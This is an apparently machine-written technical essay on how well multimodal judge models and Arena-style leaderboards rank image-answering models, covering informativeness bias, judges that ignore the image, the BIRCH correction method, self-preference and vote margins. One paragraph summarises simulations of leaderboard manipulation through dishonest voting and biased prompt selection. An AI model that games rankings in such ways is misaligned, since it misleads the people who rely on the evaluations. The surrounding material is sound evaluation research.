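- "Both cartons are on offer, so it helps to compare them by the litre. The one-litre carton is $7 with 25% off, which makes $5.25 a litre. The 1.5-litre carton is $4 with 20% off, which makes $3.20, or about $2.13 a litre. The larger carton is much better value, and an unopened carton will keep in the fridge until its use-by date."

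The numbers, discounts and arithmetic in the longer reply are all correct. Its only error is to match each price label with the wrong carton. A reader without the photo couldn't detect this from the text, and would have good reason to prefer the longer reply because it shows its working. To choose correctly, the judge has to check which label belongs to which carton, which is one of the skills the question is meant to test.

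Zou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o show how little credit a model might get for being right. They imply the following win rates for an answer, depending on whether it is the more informative one and whether people prefer it:

| | People prefer this answer | People prefer the rival |
|---|---|---|
| More informative than its rival | 85.3% | 73.7% |
| Less informative than its rival | 26.3% | 14.7% |

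Better answers have an advantage of 11.6 percentage points, compared with 59 points for more informative ones. The two kinds of pair may differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effects of quality and detail, but the difference between them is very large.

If GPT-4o judged milk questions the same way, a model that always gave the short, correct reply would win only about 26% of its contests against a model that always gave the long, wrong one. The model that can combine labels, positions and arithmetic would rank about 180 Elo points below the one that can't. A developer could therefore improve a model's ranking far more by making its replies fuller than by getting it to match the labels correctly.

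Style control could reduce the credit that the long reply gets for its length, but the judge would still have accepted a false match between labels and cartons. Padding the short reply to the same length would not correct that mistake either.

### Weak points in the evidence

GPT-4o's labels seem reliable, since people who compared 100 pairs from each benchmark agreed with it on 91% and 94% of them. But its instructions defined informativeness partly by helpfulness and relevance, so the labels also reflect GPT-4o's general preferences about text. When GPT-4o is also the judge, this may inflate its measured bias, because the same preferences helped determine the two subsets. This can't fully explain the results, since Llama and Gemini also showed large biases on pairs that GPT-4o had labelled.

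The formula also assumes that people are unbiased. It treats their choices as the right answers, so their measured informativeness bias is always zero. Zou and colleagues corrected many human errors by hand before their tests. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags over one that said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly showed far more than 27.

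Other evidence suggests that people share the bias to some extent. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), crowd workers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed text answers, and their evaluations favored answers with factual errors over answers that were too short. If the annotators of the image benchmarks sometimes made the same mistake, a judge that also made it was scored as correct, and the reported biases are too small.

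Useful detail should also win sometimes. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so choosing that answer is reasonable when a judge can't tell from the picture which one is better. A hypothetical judge could identify the better answer in a quarter of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and a quarter of those where they preferred the less informative one, then pick the more informative answer in the rest. It would have an informativeness bias of 75 points but agree with people 76% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. A low bias doesn't make a good judge either, as Phi-4 had both the lowest bias and the lowest accuracy in the table.

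The judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more or less biased. Comparing the two subsets is still a useful test for any judge, because averaging over all pairs hides the difference between them.

### Comparing answers with a corrected version

One fix is to score accuracy separately. Wu and Aji gave each aspect of an answer its own Elo rating instead of a single overall verdict. This made language models considerably better at assessing factual accuracy, but it didn't significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. A judge asked for a separate accuracy score may also still not check the photo.

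Zou and colleagues first tried having the judge answer the question itself and then compare both candidates with its answer. For GPT-4o, accuracy on the correctness-driven pairs rose from 26.3% to 31.8%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge had become too strict and rejected one answer for mentioning where a street sign stood, a detail that was true but missing from the judge's own answer.

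Their main method, BIRCH, avoids this by starting from the candidates:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image, removing claims that the image doesn't support.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one, which the researchers call an anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

In one example, an answer identified a plane as a Boeing 747. The judge replaced this with "a commercial airliner" and added that the exact model couldn't be confirmed. The anchor covers the details in both candidates, so the judge no longer has to reject a true detail because it hadn't generated that detail itself.

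| GPT-4o as judge | All pairs (%) | Informativeness-driven (%) | Correctness-driven (%) | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

BIRCH improved accuracy on both subsets. By the calculation used in the table of win rates, it raised the advantage of being the better answer from 11.6 points to 35.4. This is much more useful than the fall in bias alone, because a judge can also become less biased by getting worse at recognising good detailed answers. All eight judges improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were mostly smaller for models with weaker vision, which produce less reliable corrections.

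The method roughly doubled judging time in one test, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair. A large bias also remains, since GPT-4o still picked the answer people had rejected in more than half of the correctness-driven pairs.

Some of the remaining errors come from the anchor itself. One question asked how many likes a TikTok user had received. The right answer was 5,200 million, but the more detailed answer gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied this error into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched. In another case the anchor was correct, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer.

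The milk question would expose the same weakness. To correct the long reply, the judge has to read both labels, match them to the cartons and redo the calculation. If it can't, the false prices will go into the anchor and the long reply will match the anchor well. A judge using BIRCH is therefore least reliable on questions that require a combination of skills it doesn't have.

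## Judge models that do not check answers against the image

To grade an answer about an image, a judge model has to combine the answer with the question, which determines what it should cover, and the image, which determines whether its claims are true. Grading the two milk replies therefore requires most of the same skills as answering. But a judge can give a plausible score without using the image, because the text alone shows whether a reply addresses the question and whether its arithmetic is correct.

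### Changing what the judge receives

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested whether judges use all three inputs. A judge first gives an answer a score from 1 to 10. The researchers then change the question or the image, leave the answer as it is, and ask for a new score. They built 1,804 such tests from the images of 29 existing benchmarks, with about 200 for each of nine changes:

| Change | What a reliable judge should do |
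|---|---|
| Black image in place of the real one | Lower the score |
| No question | Lower the score |
| No question and a black image | Lower the score |
| Unrelated question | Lower the score |
| Unrelated image | Lower the score |
| Description of the image added to the question | Keep the score |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | Keep the score |
| Different brightness, colour, rotation and so on | Keep the score |
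| Keywords or the question printed on the image | Keep the score |

For the first five changes, they measure how far the score falls as a share of the furthest it could fall. If y is the original score and ŷ the new one, the measure is the average of

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1).

A fall from 9 to 3 counts as 6/8, or 0.75. For the other four changes, they measure how stable the score is, using the average of

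1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y).

A change from 8 to 6 scores 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. The best score on either measure is 1. Lee and colleagues call the first measure Bias-Deviation and the second Bias-Conformity.

They tested 26 models as judges, including these:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 | 0.869 |
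| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.858 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.958 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 | 0.570 |
| Mean of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 | 0.679 |

When given an unrelated image, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 29.6% of the possible amount. At that rate, an answer that had scored 9 would still get about 6.6. Gemini 3 Pro would lower the same score to about 1.4, and Claude Opus 4.5 to about 1.3.

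In one case, the question asked for a sum based on a note in a financial report, and whether it matched the report's total budget. The researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as unrelated but treated this as unimportant. It graded only the answer's internal consistency, although the numbers it needed to check were in the missing report.

The averages make the weaker judges look better than they are. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0 on the first five changes and 1 on the other four, for an average of 0.44. A judge that compared the question with the answer but never looked at the image could reach 0.56, close to GPT-4.1 mini's score of 0.570.

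Two of the nine changes are also questionable tests. One removes the question. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.278 on it, but many answers restate the question, so a judge can check a claim such as "The tag on the shirt indicates the size as M" against the photo alone. The other alters the image's appearance, sometimes by mirroring it. Mirroring can make a correct "left" wrong, so a judge may be right to lower its score. Neither problem affects the results with unrelated images.

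### Reasoning, refusals and better instructions

Reasoning before grading usually helped. Lee and colleagues ran four models with and without it, and reasoning raised the models' average scores by 0.043 to 0.077. But it didn't reliably make judges notice an unrelated image. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower on that test with reasoning (0.959) than without it (0.973), and GPT-5.1 and o3 got their low scores at a high reasoning setting.

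The judges had to give a number even when they couldn't judge the answer, which might have caused the bias. To check, the researchers repeated the tests with three judges that could reply "N/A". Across all nine changes, these judges refused 6.5% to 26.1% of the time, and excluding the refusals changed the averages little. The researchers conclude that the lack of an "N/A" option doesn't explain the bias.

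However, the overall figures combine changes with very different refusal rates. GPT-5 mini refused to grade 87.3% of answers when both the question and the image were missing, but only 8.8% with a black image and 4.0% with an unrelated one. If each refusal counts as the largest possible fall in score, its result rises from 0.337 to 0.89 with both inputs missing, but only from 0.183 to 0.25 with an unrelated image. The objection therefore explains most of GPT-5 mini's failures when both inputs were missing, but very few of those with an unrelated image.

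A clearer prompt, which instructed GPT-5 mini to set out its criteria, inspect each input and then combine its findings, raised the model's result with unrelated images from 0.183 to 0.399. However, its result with unrelated questions fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and its scores became less stable under the harmless changes, so its overall average rose only from 0.612 to 0.645. The same prompt raised a Qwen judge's average from 0.660 to 0.726 and barely helped LLaVA-Critic.

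These judges graded one answer at a time, so their failures matter for fixed tests graded by a model as well as for win rates. If the grader doesn't check answers against the image, a benchmark can require six skills and still give full marks to a fluent answer that used only some of them.

### One wrong detail in a good answer

A judge that notices an unrelated image, which should be easy, may still miss a price label matched to the wrong carton. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested smaller errors in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They took good answers to questions about images and put one error into each, such as a book on top of a table instead of under it, or a growth rate of 12% instead of 15%. They did the same with generated images. People checked the results, more than 4,000 altered answers and images covering 40 kinds of change.

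The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. In single scoring, a judge missed an error if its score stayed the same. In pairwise comparison, it missed an error if it failed to choose the original answer over the altered one. The researchers also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which shouldn't affect the verdict. These are the ranges across the four judges for answers about images:

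| Method | Errors missed (%) | Harmless changes correctly ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, plain prompt | 32.3–44.1 | 43.1–50.0 |
| Single score, separate criteria | 24.6–33.3 | 26.3–42.5 |
| Pairwise, plain prompt | 13.1–22.8 | 12.8–18.3 |
| Pairwise, separate criteria | 11.6–15.7 | 12.3–22.2 |
| Single score, with a reference answer | 15.1–21.8 | 17.3–26.1 |

The highest miss rate for answers about images was 47.6%, from a single-scoring prompt with a general rubric. Miss rates exceeded 50% only when the judges graded generated images. In answers, the errors hardest to catch with single scores involved visible details, such as objects, attributes and positions, and the meaning of a scene. The judges sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

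Pairwise comparison did much better, which counts in favour of win rates. A judge that saw no difference between two answers would pick the right one about half the time, but these judges did so at least 77% of the time. The single scores are harder to interpret because they often changed even when the changes to an answer were harmless. With the plain prompt, Gemini's score changed for 68% of the answers with errors and 57% of those with harmless changes, so some of the score changes that look like caught errors may be random variation.

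The pairwise advantage may not be as large when judges compare rival models. The two answers in these tests were nearly identical, so the difference between them showed the judge which detail to check. Rival models' answers usually differ in length, style and many claims, and informativeness bias can then lead the judge to favour the wrong one. The judges also picked a winner in more than three quarters of the pairs of equally good answers, so many small differences in win rate may not reflect any difference in quality.

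More reasoning didn't consistently help here either. It improved the scoring of single answers about images but generally made pairwise comparison worse. Gemini was the best pairwise judge, but this result calls for some caution because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the original answers and the errors.

### Seeing the detail and still accepting the error

A judge may accept a wrong detail because it misread the image, or because it followed the answer's description instead of its own reading. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They kept the image and changed a colour, count or position in a correct answer, while leaving its reasoning plausible. They also asked the judge the original question directly to test whether it could read the image. They call a judge's failure to mark down an altered answer "perceptual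 judgment bias", whichever the cause.

| Judge | Misread the image (%) | Read it correctly but accepted the error (%) | All errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Flex-Judge-7B, retrained | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

More than half of each judge's errors were of the second kind. These errors resemble composition failures because the judge could read the image but didn't use what it read when grading. The evidence for both comes from separate runs.

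The judges did better when the altered answer also contained faulty reasoning, because they could then reject it from the text alone. A convincing argument may make them do worse, as reported in the title of *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026).

Park and colleagues retrained Flex-Judge on about 3,000 examples. Each contained, from best to worst, a correct answer, a version with a visual error, and a version with errors in both vision and reasoning. The judge ranked all three and earned a higher reward the closer its ranking was to that order. Its error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%, but the test used the same kind of alteration as the training.

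The judge's agreement with people on ordinary pairs, excluding ties, rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples, agreement reached 64.1% with ordinary preference data and 64.8% with the new method, so most of that gain seems to come from extra practice at choosing between answers. The judges were small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how much the strongest judges would gain.

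### Newer judges, and a false alarm

Some tests alter the image instead of the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) warn in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that these tests can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a chart shows a bar at 40 and an answer gives its value as 50. A tester redraws the bar at 50, which makes the answer correct. If the judge still marks the answer wrong, it may have ignored the chart, or looked at it and missed the edit.

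To tell these apart, the researchers also test the judge on the original image and count how often it scores a correct answer above one with a false visual detail. On a set of 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision scored the correct answer higher for all 22 original images, even though it had seemed to ignore the pictures because its verdict never changed after the edits.

This objection is weak against the test with unrelated images, because a judge that looks at a picture of elephants could not mistake it for a financial report. It matters more for tests with small edits, where the typical judge responded to only about half the edits to details it could read in the original image.

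Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, did best on both tests. Its verdict followed the edits 70% of the time, after subtracting changes caused by editing alone, and it preferred the correct answer on the original image 87% of the time. GPT-4o scored 43% and 65%. However, neither test predicted how well a judge would choose among several answers. On chart questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a visually wrong answer only 11% of the time, the lowest rate among eight judges, despite low averages on both tests. VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to check reasoning about images, had much higher averages but picked a wrong answer 42% of the time.

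Newer judges still make many mistakes when they compare pictures. *VisionQ* (2026) tests whether they can pick which of several processed images best meets a stated criterion, such as the shape of an object. The strongest judge agreed with experts on 68.6% of questions, compared with 32.2% expected by chance. The task requires judges to inspect images closely but not to check written answers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they grade replies.

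### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. Lee and colleagues examined the scores that judges gave to answers from three models and found that judges tended to rate their own answers more highly. They had no human scores for the same answers, so real differences in quality may explain part of the gap.

Small tests with 200 questions and five judges also measured position and verbosity bias. The judges varied widely in how consistent they were when the order of the answers changed. They did worse on padded answers, which some judges strongly preferred.

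*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) gives better evidence of self-preference because it compares the judge's scores with people's. GPT-4o scored answers from GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, 0.85 points higher than people did. It scored answers from open models about the same as people did, or lower. A Gemini 3 judge scored every model higher than people did, which is leniency more than favouritism.

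Guo and colleagues found no self-preference on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where the judge only checks for required facts. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus 5 scored itself 0.44 points lower than judges from other companies did. A judge probably has less room to reward a familiar style when it checks a list of facts than when it gives a general quality score.

### When a reference answer can replace the image

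A reference answer lets a judge model grade by comparing two texts. If the reference gives a sign's text as "Platform 4", the judge can reject "Platform 7" without seeing the image, because someone has already read the sign. MM-Vet's grader works this way and never sees the image.

Judging without the image works well for short, factual answers. In *VISTAQA* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, which can't take images, agreed with people about the correctness of 250 answers almost as well as GPT-5.4 did (0.840 and 0.864, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026) used two judges to grade the same answers about slides, and the overall scores were 77.16% and 76.98%. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), one of the researchers checked 719 of a judge's decisions against the stated facts and accepted 718. That check didn't test whether the stated facts were right,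 and a judge given wrong facts will reject correct answers.

Even a judge that sees the image can make errors that mostly go in one direction. *VisualNeedle* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade answers that don't match the reference exactly, and gives it the image as well. People reviewed 1,800 of these grades and disagreed with 64, including 61 where the automatic grading had accepted a wrong answer. The errors raised scores by about 3.2 points on average, which is enough to matter when comparing two models with close scores if one benefits more than the other.

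References are less reliable for longer answers. In Khan and colleagues' tests, judges with a correct reference still gave full marks to 15% to 22% of the answers with an error. The conditions favoured the judges, because the reference and the altered answer were identical except for the error. With a paraphrased reference, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%.

A detailed reference can also make a judge reject good short answers. On the Japanese safety test, GPT-4o found 70% of the unsafe answers with a reference, up from 34% without one, but it also marked down safe replies as brief as "No" because they lacked the reference's detail. Gemini 3 didn't make this mistake with the same references.

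For the milk question, a reference could give the two prices per litre as well as the right carton, but the judge still could not use it to check claims it leaves out, such as the brand or the use-by date. For an open request like "Explain this image", such claims can make up most of the answer, so the judge has to check them against the image.

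## What comparisons cost and how easily rankings change

Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and a method like BIRCH roughly doubles the time each call takes. The total also grows with the number of models, because each new model can be compared with all the earlier ones.

### Counting the judge calls

With k models, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs for every prompt. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so comparing all of them on 500 prompts takes 39,000 comparisons, or 78,000 judge calls if each pair is judged in both orders. The models write only 6,500 answers, so most of the calls are for judging. The 102 models on Arena's vision board of March 2026 make 5,151 pairs, and the same procedure would take about 5.2 million judge calls.

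Developers charge for judge calls by the token, with separate rates for what the model reads and what it writes. In the comparisons that Chou and colleagues collected, a prompt averaged 90 tokens and an answer 394, so a judge reads about 880 tokens for the prompt and two answers. The table assumes that the image and the judge's instructions bring this total to 2,500 tokens, and that the judge writes either a 300-token verdict or 2,000 tokens of reasoning. It uses the November prices in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings.

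| Judge | Price per million tokens (read / written) | 78,000 short verdicts | 78,000 verdicts with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $234 | $731 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 / $10 | $624 | $1,950 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1,248 | $3,900 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $3,120 | $9,750 |

Real bills could be much higher, because current models often write longer answers and a judge may inspect an image many times. The price per token is also a poor guide to the total cost. On the scientific images of VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis found that the cost of answering a task varied nearly 100-fold between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same token prices and scored about the same, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

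### Paying people to compare

Human judges cost more. At one minute per comparison, 39,000 comparisons take 650 hours, or $13,000 at an assumed $20 an hour. Checking the prices per litre in two replies about milk takes longer than a minute, so prompts that combine skills are among the most expensive to judge well.

In *Vibe-Eval*, Padlewski, Bain and colleagues (2024) compared 13 models on 269 prompts about images. They paid an annotation company to collect around 20,000 human preferences, but they don't say how much they paid.

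The researchers saved work by showing each annotator four answers at once, with the image and a reference answer. Four answers make six pairs, so collecting 20,000 preferences required reading only about 13,000 answers, compared with 40,000 for separate pairs. Annotators answered questions about each answer, such as how accurate it was, and the researchers derived the preferences from those replies. When asked directly for a ranking, annotators had tended to choose arbitrarily between equally good answers.

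The researchers counted only clear preferences as wins, so 71% of the human comparisons on normal prompts and 77% on hard ones were ties. At those rates, about 5,300 of the 20,000 comparisons had a winner, or 68 for each pair of models. A win rate based on 68 comparisons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This was precise enough to separate GPT-4V (1290 Elo points) from the weakest model (566), but it was weaker evidence for ranking GPT-4V above Gemini 1.5 Pro (1254). The automatic judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4V.

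Many hard prompts also required annotators with specialist knowledge, and ordinary annotators tended to rely heavily on the reference answer. When technical experts rated the answers, they were so strict that all but the top two models had similar results.

### How many votes a close contest needs

The sampling-error formula used for MM-Vet's scores also applies to win rates. With a 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors, estimating a win rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes 9,604 votes. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

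Leading models are often closer than that. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall board with 1526 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 1522. A 4-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.6%. The table shows how many direct votes between two models would be enough to distinguish various leads from a tie.

| Lead in Elo points | Predicted win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 |
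| 9 | 51.3% | 5,700 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If the true win rate is 50.6%, the win rate in a sample of 29,000 votes will fall below that about half the time, and the result will then still be compatible with a tie. Having an 80% chance of detecting the lead requires about 59,000 votes.

A leaderboard can also compare two models through their results against other opponents. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is, and their scores are already well known, the margin on its own score is roughly

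681 / √n Elo points.

This gives margins of 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,273 votes, and 5 points for Gemini 4 Argon, with 20,779, which match those on the board. The margin on the difference between their scores is about 11 points (√(10² + 5²)), far more than the 4-point lead.

A week later, IT之家 reported a lead of 7 points. Gemini 4 Carbon's vote count had fallen by 11 in the meantime, so the wider lead came from refitting the scores with other models' votes. Ranks change even faster than scores when new models arrive. IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led the board in early September with 1507 points. By mid-November it had lost only 3 points but had fallen to fifth.

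### Margins on the vision board

The overall board has its own votes and scores, so it says little about how firmly Arena can rank models on images. Arena's vision board of 13 March 2026 lists a range of plausible places next to each model's score:

| Place | Score | Votes | Range of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1288 ± 8 | 13,037 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 1279 ± 10 | 6,186 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 1278 ± 13 | 2,922 | 1–6 |
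| 9 | 1248 ± 6 | 81,858 | 5–16 |
| 17 | 1227 ± 16 | 1,446 | 6–28 |

The leader's 9-point advantage over the second model has a margin of error of about 13 points, so these votes don't establish which of the two is better. More votes shrink the margin less than the formula predicts. The ninth model has more than three times the twelfth's 23,939 votes, but both have a margin of 6 points. Part of that margin presumably comes from uncertainty in their opponents' scores, which a model's own votes do little to reduce.

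Image votes also arrive slowly. The Arena board of 15 February had 661,126 votes, so the site added about 1,270 a day over the next 26 days. If those votes were spread evenly over 5,151 pairs, each pair would get one about every four days, and collecting 5,700 direct votes between the top two models would take more than 60 years. Arena can speed this up by matching some models more often, but other pairs would then get fewer votes.

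A score based on few votes can change as more come in. In February, ByteDance's model was third, with 1267 points from 1,491 votes. By March it had twice as many votes, its score had fallen to 1254, and it was sixth. The new score was within the 16-point margin of uncertainty listed in February, but a reader who looked only at the ranks would have thought the model had got worse.

Tied ranks make such a mistake less likely. In October 2025, for example, Arena ranked two vision models joint first, with scores of 1241 ± 8 and 1234 ± 8.

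### Removing a few votes

Margins of error describe how much scores would vary if different people had voted. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few of the existing votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model.

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the votes that they estimated contributed most to the leader's advantage and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirms every change they report, although removing a smaller set of votes might have the same effect.

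The third column below uses plain scores. The fourth uses a ranking in which models share first place if their margins overlap, and it counts any change in the group in first place.

| Data | Total | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| VisionArena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
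| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |

In both of the decisive text votes, a GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect because each vote moves the scores in proportion to how far the result is from the prediction. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even contest.

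The 28 image votes were the most damaging ones the search could find, so the result overstates how easily chance would change the leader. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the VisionArena votes, about 300, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials. The text leader kept its place in 77 of 100.

The basketball data also shows that a ranking can be this fragile without careless voters. Its stability depends mostly on how close the top two are. MT-Bench was much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions. But it also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

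Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended this test to added and reversed votes. On nearly the same VisionArena data, reversing 25 votes or removing 50 changed the leader. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only 28, so these counts depend on the search method and possibly on details such as how ties are treated. Adding votes didn't change the leader, even when the added votes came to 5% of the data. Lower places were easier to change. Removing four votes swapped the models in 14th and 15th place, although it took 43 to make the new order clear beyond the margins of error.

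Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. In simulations on more than 100,000 text votes, Fleisig and colleagues found that voting dishonestly, biasing the choice of prompts and entering extra models could each raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and by up to 45 in combination. The largest gains required up to about a tenth as many votes as the data already contained. The simulations used stored votes, so they don't show how much of this manipulation a live site would detect and block.

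### Cheaper designs and their price

A ranking doesn't require comparing every pair of models. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other models, and 12 pairs are enough to connect 13 models. The simplest design compares every model only with the same fixed baseline.

The saving reduces precision. The next table assumes that the 13 models are about equally strong, one of them is the baseline, and all verdicts are independent. The margin applies to the difference between two models other than the baseline.

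| Design, 500 prompts | Comparisons | Judge calls, both orders | Margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 39,000 | 78,000 | ±12 |
| Fixed baseline | 6,000 | 12,000 | ±43 |

A tester using the fixed baseline would need 6,500 prompts and 78,000 comparisons to reach ±12, twice as many comparisons as with all pairs. The baseline therefore requires fewer comparisons only if the tester accepts a rougher ranking or often adds new models. Adding a fourteenth model takes 500 comparisons with the baseline and 6,500 with all pairs.

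The independence assumption makes the all-pairs design look better than it is, because all its comparisons use the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happen to favour one model, comparing it with more of the other models on the same prompts won't correct the error.

A baseline also becomes less useful as models improve. If one model beats it 94% of the time and another 96%, the Elo formula puts them 74 points apart. But with 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

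VisionArena-Bench, an automatic test that Chou and colleagues built from their users' prompts, has this design. They kept single-message conversations in English, sorted them into topics using both the images and the text, and drew 500 prompts evenly from the topics. GPT-4o compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's in both orders, so testing a new model takes 1,000 judge calls. These would cost about $8 at Gemini 4 Carbon's prices and the token counts assumed earlier for short verdicts. On the live site, a developer waits days or weeks for enough votes.

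The test's ranking of 16 models had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the live vision leaderboard of October 2024, compared with 0.802 for WildVision's similar test. About six of the 120 model pairs were in reversed order. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Sonnet as the baseline left the rank correlation unchanged, so the result didn't depend on using GPT-4 Turbo.

This is good evidence that 500 prompts and a judge can predict how people will vote. It's much weaker evidence that the rankings reflect correctness, since GPT-4o and the site's voters both favour detailed answers and can agree for that reason. The 16 models also ranged from small open models to the best models of 2024, which makes a high rank correlation easier to reach.

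Like any static benchmark, VisionArena-Bench can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to score well with its judge. It leaves out follow-up questions and languages other than English, which the live site includes. If 5% of its 500 prompts combine several skills, a model's win rate on those 25 prompts has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

### One ranking for each combination of skills

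A site could instead publish a separate ranking for each combination of skills, but each ranking would need its own votes. Even in VisionArena's broad coding category, three of the 17 models had fewer than 100 votes, which means a margin of error of at least 68 Elo points.

MM-Vet has 14 combinations of two or more skills. The table uses the 681 / √n formula to estimate how many votes 14 such rankings would take, counting each vote towards both models in the comparison.

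| Models and margin per score | One ranking | 14 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 102 models, ±10 points | 237,000 | 3.3 million |
| 13 models, ±10 points | 30,000 | 422,000 |
| 102 models, ±35 points | 19,000 | 270,000 |
| 13 models, ±35 points | 2,500 | 34,000 |

If 5% of the 694,202 votes on the March vision board were on prompts that combine skills, there would be about 35,000 such votes. That would be enough only for the last row of the table, and only if all those votes were between the same 13 models and spread evenly over the 14 combinations. The margin of error on the difference between two models would then be about 49 points, and the leader on the March board was ahead of each of the next 13 models by no more than that.
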